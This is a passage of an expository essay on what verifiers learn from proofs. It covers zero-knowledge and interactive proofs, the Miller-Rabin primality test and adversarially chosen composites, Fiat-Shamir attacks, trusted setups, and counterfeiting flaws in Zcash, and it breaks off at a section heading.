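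A trustworthy recording of the messages wouldn't be enough either, because Vera might have told the prover her coin tosses in advance. Vera knows she didn't, so part of her evidence comes from having been the verifier, and Tom can't get that part by reading. He can take her word for it, but then he is again relying on another person's report of a check. Or he can ask the prover for 20 rounds of his own. He needs the prover's cooperation for that, whereas someone who reads that a number has passed random primality tests can rerun them alone.

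Vera can also be wrong about her own part of the protocol. If the prover supplied the random number generator on her computer, her 20 rounds may be worthless. She needs to know how her questions were chosen, even though she doesn't need to know how the prover gets its answers.

An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows how a secret choice can let the verifier learn more than an outsider. The verifier picks a random number x and sends the prover the remainder when x² is divided by n, the product of two large primes. The prover replies with y, a random number whose square leaves the same remainder. An outsider learns nothing from these messages, since anyone could produce such a pair by choosing y first and computing the remainder from it. But the verifier also knows x, and half the time she can find a prime factor of n by computing the greatest common divisor of x + y and n.

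Goldreich and Yair Oren showed that zero-knowledge proofs need both interaction and some chance of error, which might suggest that a proof that hides the reason can never be passed on. Part of their argument is that a verifier who never accepts a false claim would still never accept one if she fixed all her coin tosses at zero in advance. The prover could then work out all her questions and put its answers in a single message. She could use copies of that message to convince other people, which she couldn't do before, so the proof would not be zero-knowledge.

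Ilango's 2025 paper *Gödel in Cryptography* gets around this by relaxing the definition. A simulator no longer has to exist, as long as a chosen logical system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, has no short proof that none exists. Under three well-studied but unproved assumptions, this allows one-message proofs that never establish anything false and still hide the solution. Anyone who receives such a proof can pass it on, so Tom could check it himself without trusting Vera, and neither of them would learn the solution.

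### Proofs that the prover knows something

Blum (1986) writes in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* that a zero-knowledge proof is strong evidence both that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it. Sometimes only the second is of interest. For example, every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so nobody needs a protocol to show that one exists, but it may be worth showing that a particular person knows the factorisation of a given number.

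Feige, Fiat and Shamir formally defined such proofs of knowledge in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (1987). Their motivating example, which they admit is technically inaccurate, is a mathematician who has settled Fermat's last theorem, then still an open problem. She could convince a sceptic that she had settled it without revealing whether she had found a proof or a counterexample, so he would learn about her knowledge but nothing about the theorem itself.

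It isn't obvious what it means for a program to know something. Here, a prover counts as knowing a solution if someone could get the solution out of it by running it repeatedly. The definition requires an extractor, a program that can reset the prover to an earlier point and run it again with different questions. If a prover has a reasonable chance of convincing the verifier, the extractor must almost always be able to obtain a solution from it.

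The protocol for showing that two graphs are the same up to relabelling is an example. The prover sends a shuffled copy, and the extractor asks for the relabelling from the first graph to the copy. The extractor then resets the prover to the moment just after it sent the copy and asks for the relabelling from the second graph instead. If both answers are right, combining the first relabelling with the reverse of the second gives the secret, which is the relabelling from the first graph to the second.

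A prover who could answer only one of the two questions in every round would have a one in 2²⁰ chance of passing 20 rounds. Any prover with a better chance must reach some round where it could answer both. The extractor can find that round by resetting the prover to try both questions in each round, then continuing from whichever one gets a correct answer. A real verifier can't reset the prover. If she could, she would learn the secret too, and the protocol wouldn't be zero-knowledge.

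This is a weak notion of knowledge. Feige and colleagues note that the prover may not be "aware" of the solution, which could be in a part of its code that it can't reach. They also warn that passing once is only circumstantial evidence of knowledge, since the prover may have been lucky. In *On Defining Proofs Of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich later argued that the commonly cited definitions were unsatisfactory and proposed a better one.

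The verifier is now checking a fact about the prover, but only what the prover has, not how the prover got it. Cole could have used such a protocol to convince his audience that he had the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 without revealing them. Someone who had found the factors on a slip of paper in his coat could have done the same. Feige, Fiat and Shamir designed their scheme for proving identity. Each person shows that they know a secret number without giving the verifier anything to reuse, but a thief who had stolen the number would also pass as its owner.

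In *A logic of interactive proofs*, Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021) treat a run of the protocol as itself a reason. The run can justify the verifier in believing that the prover knows something, even though she never sees the prover's evidence. Hardwig's principle, that someone who knows that another person knows a claim also knows it, holds in their logic too. But the verifier has tested whether the prover knows the claim, whereas Hardwig's layperson had to trust that the expert did.

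### Whether the protocol is a proof

In *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science*, the philosopher Justin Bledin (2007) asks what all this should teach philosophers. He introduces the subject with a story about a cat, Dimitri, who wants a mouse, Fievel, to enter his new maze, which has a north gate and a south gate. Fievel won't try it unless he is sure there is a way through, but showing him the way would spoil the game. Fievel suggests that Dimitri drop him somewhere inside. Fievel will then choose a gate at random, and Dimitri must lead him out through it.

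In a fair maze Dimitri can always do this. In a trick maze, no spot connects to both gates, so he fails at least half the time, and his chance of passing all K trials is at most 1 in 2ᴷ. Fievel ends up with walks between the gates and various spots inside. He could have got similar walks by wandering in through a gate himself, stopping after a while and turning back. Bledin admits that the walks might happen to join up into a route through the maze, and suggests that Dimitri could blindfold Fievel for most of each walk.

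The published paper, *Challenging epistemology* (2008), concludes that interactive zero-knowledge proofs are not mathematical proofs. It also considers lessons people might draw for the epistemology of mathematics, such as that it should make room for interaction or probabilistic evidence, or that whatever has the power to persuade should count as a proof. In a reviewer's summary, Bledin finds these lessons "either vintage or misleading". The inventors, Goldwasser and colleagues, had been bolder in their original 1985 paper, writing that any efficient method of communicating a proof implies "a definition of proof".

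The graph protocol supports Bledin's first conclusion. After 20 rounds the verifier has 20 shuffled graphs and 20 correct answers, but she can't name a feature that one graph has and the other lacks. A mathematical proof might identify such a feature, for example by showing that only one of them contains a triangle. An ordinary proof does show that if the graphs are the same, a shuffled copy contains no information about the coin, but this is a theorem about the protocol. To reach a conclusion about her two graphs, she also needs to know that the prover answered correctly 20 times, that her coin was fair and that nobody saw it. These are observations of particular events, so her belief isn't justified by reason alone (a priori).

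The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow responded to Bledin's essay in *Proofs Still Not Dead* (2008), a post on his blog Computational Complexity. He accepts the probability of error, since it can be as small as anyone likes, and the interaction, since he learns every proof by interacting with a person or a paper. He objects that nobody can savour or share an interactive proof. He compares the verifier to someone who learns that there is a Mona Lisa, possibly without any idea of what it looks like. This is a good reason to want an ordinary proof as well, but it isn't a reason for the verifier to be less confident that the graphs differ.

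Bledin also seems right that interaction and probabilistic evidence are not new. Even the graph protocol's method is familiar from blind tastings. Someone who can't taste the difference between two wines can secretly pour one or the other and see whether a taster keeps identifying it correctly. After 20 correct answers, the pourer should believe that the wines differ, though they still taste the same to her.

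But the taster might be going by the temperature of the glass or the look on her face, and she can rule out only the clues she thinks of. In the graph protocol, a theorem rules out every clue in the message, however capable the party being tested is. The theorem doesn't cover clues outside the message. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note that their model ignores how long each party takes to reply, which might reveal something in practice.

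We may learn more about testimony than about mathematics from the theorem. Hardwig's layperson could examine only the expert, but in the graph protocol each question tests the claim itself, and the verifier's ignorance of the subject doesn't weaken the test. Bledin's word "misleading" does fit the idea that persuasiveness makes something a proof, because a charming liar can also persuade people. Soundness limits how often the verifier accepts a false claim, however persuasive the prover is.

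Interactive proofs also seem able to establish more claims than written ones. ILLC's *Proving Everything While Revealing Nothing* (2026) explains that they can verify the result of any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an exponentially long time. According to Vadhan, complexity theorists believe that this covers many more claims than those with short written proofs. If they are right, a prover could convince the verifier of some true claims only through conversation, because any written proof would be too long for her to read.

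## A number declared prime by random tests

The verifier in an interactive proof puts random questions to a prover, but she can also use random choices to test a claim by herself. The Miller–Rabin test lets anyone with a computer check whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime, with only a tiny chance of error. Gary Miller published the idea behind it in 1976, and Michael Rabin turned it into a random test in 1980. A number that fails the test is certainly composite, but a number that passes might be composite too.

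### How a round works

One round of the test on an odd number n goes like this:

1. Subtract 1 from n, then keep halving until the result is odd.
2. Pick a random whole number below n, known as the base.
3. Raise the base to the odd power from step 1 and find the remainder after dividing by n.
4. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes.
5. If not, square the remainder, divide by n again and look at the new remainder. Repeat this until there has been one squaring fewer than there were halvings. If n − 1 turns up along the way, n passes. Otherwise n is composite.

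For example, 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13. Halving 90 once gives 45. With base 2, the remainder of 2⁴⁵ on division by 91 is 57, which is neither 1 nor 90. Because 90 was halved only once, there are no squarings to do, and 91 fails. But 91 passes with base 10. Since 10³ is one less than a multiple of 91, it behaves like −1, so 10⁴⁵ behaves like (−1)¹⁵ and the remainder is 90.

A prime p passes with every base. Fermat proved that if p doesn't divide the base, then the base raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by p. And if x² leaves a remainder of 1, then p divides (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, so x leaves a remainder of either 1 or p − 1. The repeated squarings lead up to Fermat's power, so they must either start at 1 or reach p − 1 just before the first 1.

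The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, breaks this pattern. Halving 560 four times gives 35. Raising 2 to the 35th power and then squaring three times gives the remainders 263, 166, 67 and 1 on division by 561. The square of 67 leaves 1, although 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. Yet 561 passes the simpler Fermat test, which checks only whether the 560th power leaves 1, with every base that shares no factor with it.

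The number 91 passes the test for 18 of its 90 possible bases. Louis Monier and Rabin proved that any odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of its bases. If the verifier picks t bases at random, a composite number therefore has at most a 4⁻ᵗ chance of passing every round. Ten rounds lower this limit to one in 1,048,576, the same as 20 rounds of the graph protocol, and 40 rounds lower it to one in 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

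This limit holds for every composite number, even one supplied by an adversary who knows exactly how the test works, as long as he cannot predict the bases.

### Random numbers and chosen numbers

Encryption software mostly uses the test to generate primes, picking random odd numbers until one passes. For this purpose, the 4⁻ᵗ limit greatly overstates the chance of error, because most large composite numbers have very few misleading bases. In *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993) worked out limits on the chance that such a search ends with a composite number. The chance is at most 2⁻⁴⁴ for 100-bit numbers with ten rounds, and at most 2⁻⁷⁵ for 600-bit numbers with a single round.

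The last figure is remarkable because only about one in 200 odd numbers of that size is prime. If every composite number passed a round a quarter of the time, a number that passed one round would have only about a 2% chance of being prime. Nearly all the confidence comes from knowing that the software picked the number at random.

The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, set the number of rounds from a table based on these results. The table was meant to keep the error rate below 2⁻⁸⁰ and listed fewer rounds for larger numbers. That was fine for numbers the software had picked itself, but programs also use such libraries to test numbers from someone else.

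Testing a supplied prime matters in the Diffie–Hellman method, in which two parties agree on a secret key by exchanging messages in public, using a large prime that doesn't have to be secret. If someone supplies a suitably chosen composite number instead, an eavesdropper may be able to work out the key. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) mentions socat, a data-transfer tool popular with security professionals, whose developers discovered that the 1,024-bit "prime" in their code was composite. Nobody could say how the number had got there, so the developers couldn't rule out that someone had planted it to eavesdrop on users.

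Albrecht and colleagues built composite numbers to fool the tests in popular libraries. Some of the results, for the versions current in 2018, were as follows, with t standing for the number of rounds:

| Library | Documented error rate | Highest rate at which their composites passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1 in 16 |
| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | 4⁻ᵗ | always, for up to 15 rounds |
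| GNU Mini-GMP 6.1.2 | 4⁻ᵗ | always, for up to 101 rounds |
| LibTomCrypt 1.18.1 | 4⁻ᵗ | always |
| JSBN 1.4 | below 2⁻ᵗ | always |
| Java 10 | below 2⁻ᵗ | never, for numbers of 100 bits or more |

OpenSSL did too few rounds because it applied a limit for random numbers to numbers that an attacker could choose. The general theorem still held, since it allows a bad number up to a one in 16 chance of passing two rounds. If a program quietly rejects a bad number and lets the sender try another, an attacker who keeps sending them has a better than even chance of success by the eleventh.

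The libraries whose tests always failed had a different problem that more rounds might not have fixed. GMP's random number generator always started from the same state, so its bases depended only on the number under test. LibTomCrypt and JSBN took theirs from a fixed list of primes. The 4⁻ᵗ limit depends on the bases being random, and an attacker who can predict them can look for a composite number that passes the test with those bases.

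OpenSSL's key exchange was safe because it required both p and (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and Albrecht and colleagues couldn't construct an unsafe p that passed both checks. But they constructed numbers that passed the checks in two other libraries, Bouncy Castle and Botan, and these numbers would have let an eavesdropper recover the key.

They told the developers, whose responses in 2018 varied. WolfSSL switched from a fixed list to pseudorandom bases and did more rounds when checking key-exchange numbers. Botan also added rounds and a second kind of test. Bouncy Castle replaced its checking function with a list of approved numbers, and the LibTom developers planned to replace their fixed bases. OpenSSL was already revising its code for other reasons, but its default settings remained weak against numbers chosen to fool the test. GMP and Cryptlib made no changes, though Cryptlib's developers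 pointed to a comment in the code about the test's limitations.

Albrecht and colleagues recommended the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test. Java does so well in the table because it uses this combination. Nobody has found a composite number that passes Baillie–PSW or proved that none exists, so confidence that it can withstand an attacker rests on capable people having failed to fool it. Two of the researchers, Massimo and Paterson, later designed a test with a guarantee for all inputs. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, they kept it as simple as possible so that developers would not misuse it.

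A verifier who picked a large number at random herself can stop testing after a round or two. Stopping that early would be dangerous if the number came from a stranger, but she can do 40 rounds with bases he couldn't have predicted, and then she doesn't need to know anything about him. So knowing where a number came from saves her some computing, but it is never necessary.

### Reading about someone else's test

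Despite these tiny error rates, mathematicians don't accept a random test as proof that a number is prime. The mathematician David Harel wrote that probabilistic methods are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but apparently not for mathematical truth. In 1997 the philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason for this attitude, meaning one that concerns gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. In a mailing-list message titled *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis said he was inclined to think that results confirmed this way should appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal.

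*What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis, 2002) examines the reasons mathematicians might give for insisting on a proof. The obvious reason, greater reliability, can't be the right one, because they accept some proofs that are less reliable than random tests. Dividing a number by everything up to its square root can prove that it is prime, but for a 30-digit number this can take about 10¹⁵ divisions. Forty rounds of Miller–Rabin take several thousand multiplications. A person or computer is much more likely to make a mistake somewhere in the divisions than to be unlucky with 40 random bases. Faster methods of proof exist, but mathematicians accept the slow one too.

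A reader can go back and look for a mistake in a proof, and perhaps that makes proofs better, but Fallis replies that the search often fails. He cites two groups of topologists who had proved contradictory results, where nobody could find an error in either proof. Someone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can try more bases. Understanding can't be the reason to prefer proofs either, since a long list of failed divisions proves that a number is prime but provides very little understanding.

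He admits that mathematicians might dislike being wrong through bad luck more than being wrong through their own mistakes, which would explain their behaviour. But he doesn't see why they should mind bad luck so much if accepting the risk of it would make them wrong less often.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts all of this for the sake of argument and offers a reason that Fallis had not considered. Mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that a suitable expert can become convinced just by considering the steps. She shouldn't need to know how the author found them or whether he is honest. A published Miller–Rabin test doesn't meet this standard, because the expert has to trust that the author chose the bases independently of the number.

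For example, 91 is composite, but an author could truthfully report that it passed the test with the bases 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 22, 29, 38, 53 and 62. A reader who thought the author had picked these bases at random would conclude that a composite number had less than one chance in a million of passing all ten. But if the author had tried bases one after another and reported only those that 91 passed, he would have needed only about 50 attempts to collect ten. Rechecking the calculations in his paper would not reveal this, because they would all be correct.

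The author knows whether he cheated, but the reader can't tell from the page, just as Tom couldn't tell from Vera's record of the graph protocol.

Easwaran considers whether everyone could agree in advance on a list of bases, such as successive groups of digits from π. That would stop an author from choosing the bases, but he might still be able to choose the number. If his theorem needs only one prime from a large set, he can search the set for a composite number that passes with the agreed bases. GMP failed in this way in 2018.

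Miller's original version of the test uses an agreed list of bases, which contains every base up to about twice the square of the natural logarithm of n. For a 1,024-bit number, that is about a million bases. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, no composite number can pass with all of them, so an author can't fool the test by choosing a particular number. However, the reader has to believe the hypothesis to rely on the result.

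In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis agreed that Easwaran had found a gap in his argument. Fallis had considered only the goals of individual mathematicians, whereas transferability benefits the community. If all the evidence for a theorem is in print, later mathematicians with stricter standards can check it without relying on anyone's account of what happened in 2009.

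### A reader who runs the test again

Jackson (2009) argues in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that Easwaran asks for the wrong thing to be transferred. An author who writes that he used 100 rounds with certain random bases is reporting a historical event. A reader can't verify that by thinking about it, any more than she could verify that he first proved Lemma 4 in a different way. The mathematical content is that the number is prime and that readers can confirm this by running Miller–Rabin until they are satisfied.

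Suppose Rosa reads that a 300-digit number passed 40 rounds. She doesn't trust the author, so she ignores his bases and draws 40 of her own. If the number is composite, it has at most one chance in 2⁸⁰ of passing her test, even if the author is a fraud who spent years looking for it. He published the number before she drew her bases, so he can't have chosen it to pass with those bases unless her random number generator is predictable.

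Easwaran anticipates a case like Rosa's. He accepts that she can repeat the test, but he says that her steps differ from the author's, so she has not received the author's proof. He compares her to a scientist who repeats an experiment. It is valuable that the result is reproducible, but repeating the test gives her new evidence rather than an argument she can follow from the page.

Jackson replies that readers of ordinary proofs don't always follow the author's steps either. If a paper says "since 3/10 < 4/13", one reader might cross-multiply and another might compare decimals. Easwaran allows authors to leave such gaps, so he can't require everyone to fill them in the same way. He could instead require readers to become convinced without running any random tests, but Jackson thinks this would beg the question by assuming that deductive reasoning is better.

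Jackson seems right that once Rosa has run the test, the author's honesty should make no difference to her confidence. Easwaran is right that the printed list of bases should not convince anyone who distrusts the author. He is also right that repeating a random test isn't quite like filling in a gap. Someone who works out that 3/10 < 4/13 can see that it must be so, while Rosa can't see from her 40 passes that her number must be prime. But this difference affects only the kind of reason she has and doesn't make it weaker or stronger.

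It is less clear whether Rosa knows that the number is prime. Hamami argues in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* that she doesn't. If she knew it, she could deduce that the number would also pass with any base she hadn't tried. He compares testing bases to drawing balls from an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. If she draws 40 white balls, putting each one back, she should be almost certain that all the balls are white. But Hamami thinks she doesn't know that the next ball will be white, just as someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose.

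Someone might object that a lottery has a winner, whereas Rosa's urn probably contains no black balls. Hamami answers with an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose. A billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one number out of 100 million, so the chance that anybody wins is only 1%. It still seems wrong for a ticket holder to say she knows she has lost.

Hamami adds that Rosa knows before she runs the test that it will sometimes call a composite number prime. Ordinary proofs don't look very different in that respect, since mathematicians know that some published proofs contain errors and still say that they know theorems from reading them. Hamami could reply that an error in a proof is a failure that calls for an explanation, while an unlucky draw can happen even when the test works as it should. That difference is real, but the reply relies on the same dislike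 of bad luck that Fallis found hard to justify. Hamami says that his argument is about knowledge, and that Rosa may still be justified in believing that her number is prime.

### Certificates

If Rosa's number had failed a test, she could have published the base that exposed it, and nobody would have had to trust her. Anyone can check that 2⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 57 after division by 91, which proves that 91 is composite. Proofs that a number is prime can be almost as convenient. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a certificate, a short list of numbers that a reader can use to prove quickly that it is prime.

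A certificate for 101 consists of the number 2 and the factorisation 100 = 2 × 2 × 5 × 5. The reader divides by 101 and checks three remainders:

- 2¹⁰⁰ leaves 1.
- 2⁵⁰ leaves 100, and so doesn't leave 1. The exponent is 100 ÷ 2.
- 2²⁰ leaves 95, and so doesn't leave 1 either. The exponent is 100 ÷ 5.

Since 2¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, the first power of 2 to do so must have an exponent that divides 100. Every divisor of 100 except 100 itself also divides 50 or 20, so if an earlier power left 1, then 2⁵⁰ or 2²⁰ would too. Neither does, so the first is 2¹⁰⁰, and the first 100 powers of 2 all leave different remainders. None of these remainders shares a factor with 101, because repeatedly doubling any of them eventually gives a remainder of 1. The 100 remainders must be all the whole numbers from 1 to 100, so none of those numbers shares a factor with 101, and 101 is prime.

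For a larger prime n, the reader also needs to know that the factors listed for n − 1 are prime. The author includes certificates for those, then certificates for the primes used in them, and so on down to numbers small enough to check by hand. Pratt proved that the whole collection stays short, but it can be very hard to find because the author has to factorise n − 1. Fallis notes that mathematicians had no method that always produces a deductive proof of primality in a reasonable number of steps until 2002. According to Albrecht and colleagues, such methods tend to be slow, so most software still uses random tests.

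A reader with a certificate doesn't need to know where the prime came from or how the author found the certificate. For 101, only 40 of the 100 possible bases would work in place of the 2, so an author who tried them at random would usually have to discard some. Leaving failed bases out of a published Miller–Rabin test would be fraud, but a certificate that gives only the base that worked is just as good a proof however many he tried.

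## A compact proof of a false statement

Any reader can use a Pratt certificate to check that a number is prime, but the method works only for primality. Interactive proofs cover far more claims, but only the verifier who asked the questions has reason to trust the result. Many organisations want short proofs that work for almost any computation and that strangers can check at any time.

Blockchains need such proofs most. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and it runs very slowly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), a busy blockchain outsources most of its computing to other machines. These machines may be dishonest, so they must prove that they did the work correctly. Users of cloud services have a similar problem, as do people who want proof that someone ran a machine-learning model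 correctly. In the machine-learning case, a live exchange of questions is usually impractical, according to *zkComposer* (2026).

A prover can't hold a separate conversation with each of a million verifiers. It could talk to one verifier and publish the record, but then the others would have to trust that verifier, as Tom had to trust Vera. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that avoiding this kind of trust was the whole purpose of these systems.

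### Questions from a hash function

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to replace the live verifier with a hash function, a fixed public procedure that scrambles any amount of data into a short string that looks random. The prover hashes its first message and treats the result as the verifier's first question. It answers, hashes everything so far to get the next question, and continues until it has a complete record to publish. Anyone can redo the hashing to confirm that the prover answered the right questions.

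The method suits protocols in which the verifier only needs to be unpredictable. It wouldn't work for the graph protocol, where she has to keep her coin tosses secret.

Quanta Magazine's example is a student with 100 homework problems and a professor who has time to grade only ten. The student first publishes a hash of each answer, so that he can't change any of them later without someone noticing. He then hashes the list of hashes to find out which problems the professor will grade. If half of his answers are wrong, the chance that all ten chosen answers are right is about 1 in 1,700. If he dislikes the choice and changes an answer, the hashes change and he gets a different ten.

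But he can keep trying, because nobody sees how many versions of his homework he hashes at home, whereas a professor would notice if he handed in 1,700. Green says that designers can deal with this by making each attempt much less likely to succeed. A prover who can make 2⁵⁰ attempts, or about 10¹⁵, would easily beat a protocol with a false-acceptance rate of one in 2²⁰. At a rate of one in 2¹⁰⁰, all those attempts together would have only about one chance in 2⁵⁰ of success. To choose a safe rate, the designer has to estimate how much computing a dishonest prover can do.

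### Proofs and arguments

A prover with unlimited computing power could keep trying until a false statement was accepted, whatever error rate the designer chose. The compact proofs that blockchains use are therefore sound only against provers with limited computing power. The textbook chapter *The Zero-Knowledge Property* notes that this makes them arguments, although nearly everyone calls them proofs.

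No Pratt certificate exists for a composite number, so no amount of searching will produce one. With an argument, there usually are strings that would pass the check for a false claim, and the verifier relies on nobody being able to find one. The false-acceptance rate therefore depends on who has been searching and how powerful their computers are, as well as on the check itself.

Confidence can even depend on when the argument was produced. Suppose an argument relies on a popular hash function that someone breaks in 2040. A verifier who received the argument in 2026 can still rely on it, because nobody could have forged it then. But if the same argument turns up in 2041 and nobody can say how old it is, it may be worthless.

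### Secrets left over from the setup

Some arguments also need a trusted setup. Someone must first generate public numbers from secret random ones, then destroy the secret ones. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers can prove false statements, as the security firm zkSecurity explains in *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*. People accept this risk partly because the proofs can be tiny. In Groth16, a widely used system of this kind, a proof is 128 bytes, however large the computation.

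The usual precaution is to split the setup among many people, each of whom adds a secret number. A forger would need all of these numbers, so the system is safe if even one participant destroys hers. A verifier who took part and wiped her computer afterwards doesn't need to trust the others. Everyone else has to trust that at least one participant behaved honestly, usually with only the participants' word as evidence.

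However strict a check is otherwise, a verifier can only be so confident in it if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the prover has the secret and would use it. Relying on someone who occasionally reports a failed check as a pass has the same effect.

A setup can also go wrong when everyone is honest. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, found a mistake in the published method used for Zcash's setup. The mistake would have let anyone with the full record of the setup make false proofs and create counterfeit coins, and the company had put that record online. It took the record down, pretended that someone had deleted it by accident, and quietly fixed the system that October. Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019) reports that the company found no sign of counterfeiting and argues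 that very few people had the skill to discover the flaw, which experts had missed for years.

In February 2026, two smaller systems accepted forged proofs because their developers had skipped the last step of the setup. A thief took about $5,000 from one, and friendly hackers removed roughly $1.5 million from the other before a thief could. Anyone could have spotted this mistake in the public numbers. But if all the setup participants secretly kept their own numbers, the public ones would look normal.

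### What the 2025 paper proved

Even without a trusted setup, the verifier needs a reason to think that questions from a hash function are as good as random ones. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern gave the standard reason in 1996, when they showed that the Fiat–Shamir method is secure in the random oracle model. This model replaces the hash function with an imaginary outside party who gives a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated.

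Real hash functions aren't like that, and by the early 2000s researchers had built protocols that were secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai gave an example in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*. But the researchers had designed these protocols to fail, and most programmers ignored them. The cryptographer Ran Canetti, who had worked on some of the earliest counterexamples, told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

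In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large blockchain, asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review its plans for a prize for attacks on Fiat–Shamir. He was startled to learn that its cryptographers didn't know about the old counterexamples. The collaboration that followed led to *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025), which describes a failure in a standard type of system that people were already using.

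The system uses the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It lets a prover show that a program gives a certain output for some secret input. The protocol is sound if a live verifier asks random questions and the prover can't change the secret input after committing to it. But Khovratovich and colleagues showed that the Fiat–Shamir version could accept a false claim. They described a program with two outputs that are never equal, and constructed a proof that both outputs are zero for some secret input. The verifier always accepts this proof, and a similar one exists for every hash function.

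They also showed that almost any program can be rewritten so that its outputs stay the same but the verifier will accept a false claim about it. In Quanta Magazine's version, a program for grading homework still gives every student the right grade, but a student with wrong answers can "prove" that the program marked them correct. Running the program on test cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because its outputs are correct. The verifier would have to examine the code, or know something about who wrote it.

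Pointcheval and Stern's theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here. Their model uses a truly random function, which has no short description, so no program can contain it. A real hash function is a short program, so the program that a claim is about can include a copy of it. A real prover can therefore choose a claim with the hash function in mind, whereas the model assumes that the claim is independent of the source of the questions. Easwaran's author could likewise choose his number with the bases in mind when everyone agreed to take them from the digits of π.

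### How much it matters

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the paper was exciting as theory, but that its conditions were still "highly contrived" and he didn't expect it to break real systems. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thought people were unlikely to choose a program like the ones in the paper, because others would be more efficient. He was more worried about ordinary bugs. Canetti took the attack more seriously. Programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems, and he thought someone could slip in a malicious version without anyone noticing.

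Schneier is right that nobody would write such a program by accident, but soundness is supposed to hold against dishonest provers, who can write whatever program they like. OpenSSL's developers had overlooked much the same thing in their test for primes. Programs that contain the hash function also aren't unusual. Green notes that many systems prove that they have correctly checked an earlier proof, and a program that does this has to include the hash function the earlier proof used.

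Before publishing, the researchers told Polyhedra, a company whose Expander software used a system of this kind, and it quickly released a patch. They had suggested limiting the programs a system accepts so that none can compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, consider this highly impractical, because designers make hash functions as simple as they can, while these systems exist to check large programs. They propose instead making the prover solve a slow puzzle before it can get its question. A program that tried to predict the question would also have to solve the puzzle, which would take more computing than the system allows. The verifier only has to check the solution, which is quick.

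Arnon and Yogev proved that this works in a revised model, where the program can also query the random oracle. Their proof covers only three-message protocols, and they warn that a real attacker might exploit something the model leaves out.

Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack beyond GKR to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of the well-known Spartan and Aurora. He also showed that deriving the first question from the generated statement, rather than from the program, fixes this weakness. The system is then as sound as it would be for a statement not generated by a program.

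Some researchers now leave Fiat–Shamir out of what they claim to have proved. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a partly computer-checked proof that a version of the protocol is sound when the questions are random. It cites the 2025 attack and makes no claim about the version without a live verifier, which is the version people run.

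Thaler had good reason to worry about bugs. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik describe six systems, including Expander, whose developers had left required data out of the hash. These systems could accept proofs of impossible statements, such as a claim that someone had found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers fixed the bugs between October 2025 and March 2026. These bugs were mistakes in applying the method, whereas the 2025 attack works even when developers apply it correctly.

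### Whether anyone could have cheated

In all these systems, the verifier can ignore how the prover reached its result, and she usually couldn't find out. But her confidence depends on assumptions about what the prover could do and what it was free to choose. When someone discovers a flaw, she may have to reconsider those assumptions for proofs she accepted years ago.

On 29 May 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby discovered a flaw in Orchard, the part of Zcash that keeps payments private. The conditions its proofs checked had a gap, so since May 2022 anyone who knew about it could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. Hornby confirmed this on a private test network, and developers fixed the flaw within days. But because Orchard hides the details of payments, cryptography alone can't show whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

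Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, thought counterfeiting was unlikely because many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw, and few people had both the skill and the opportunity to exploit it. They added that users shouldn't have to rely on anyone's assessment, and proposed an upgrade that would let everyone verify the total supply of coins.

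Someone who accepted an Orchard payment in 2023 therefore has to guess whether anyone could have found the flaw by then. Their assessment seems reasonable for that year, but it would be much less reassuring for a payment made after May 2026 if nobody had fixed the flaw. Hornby found the flaw with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before.

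## The four-colour theorem and the computer that did the reasoning

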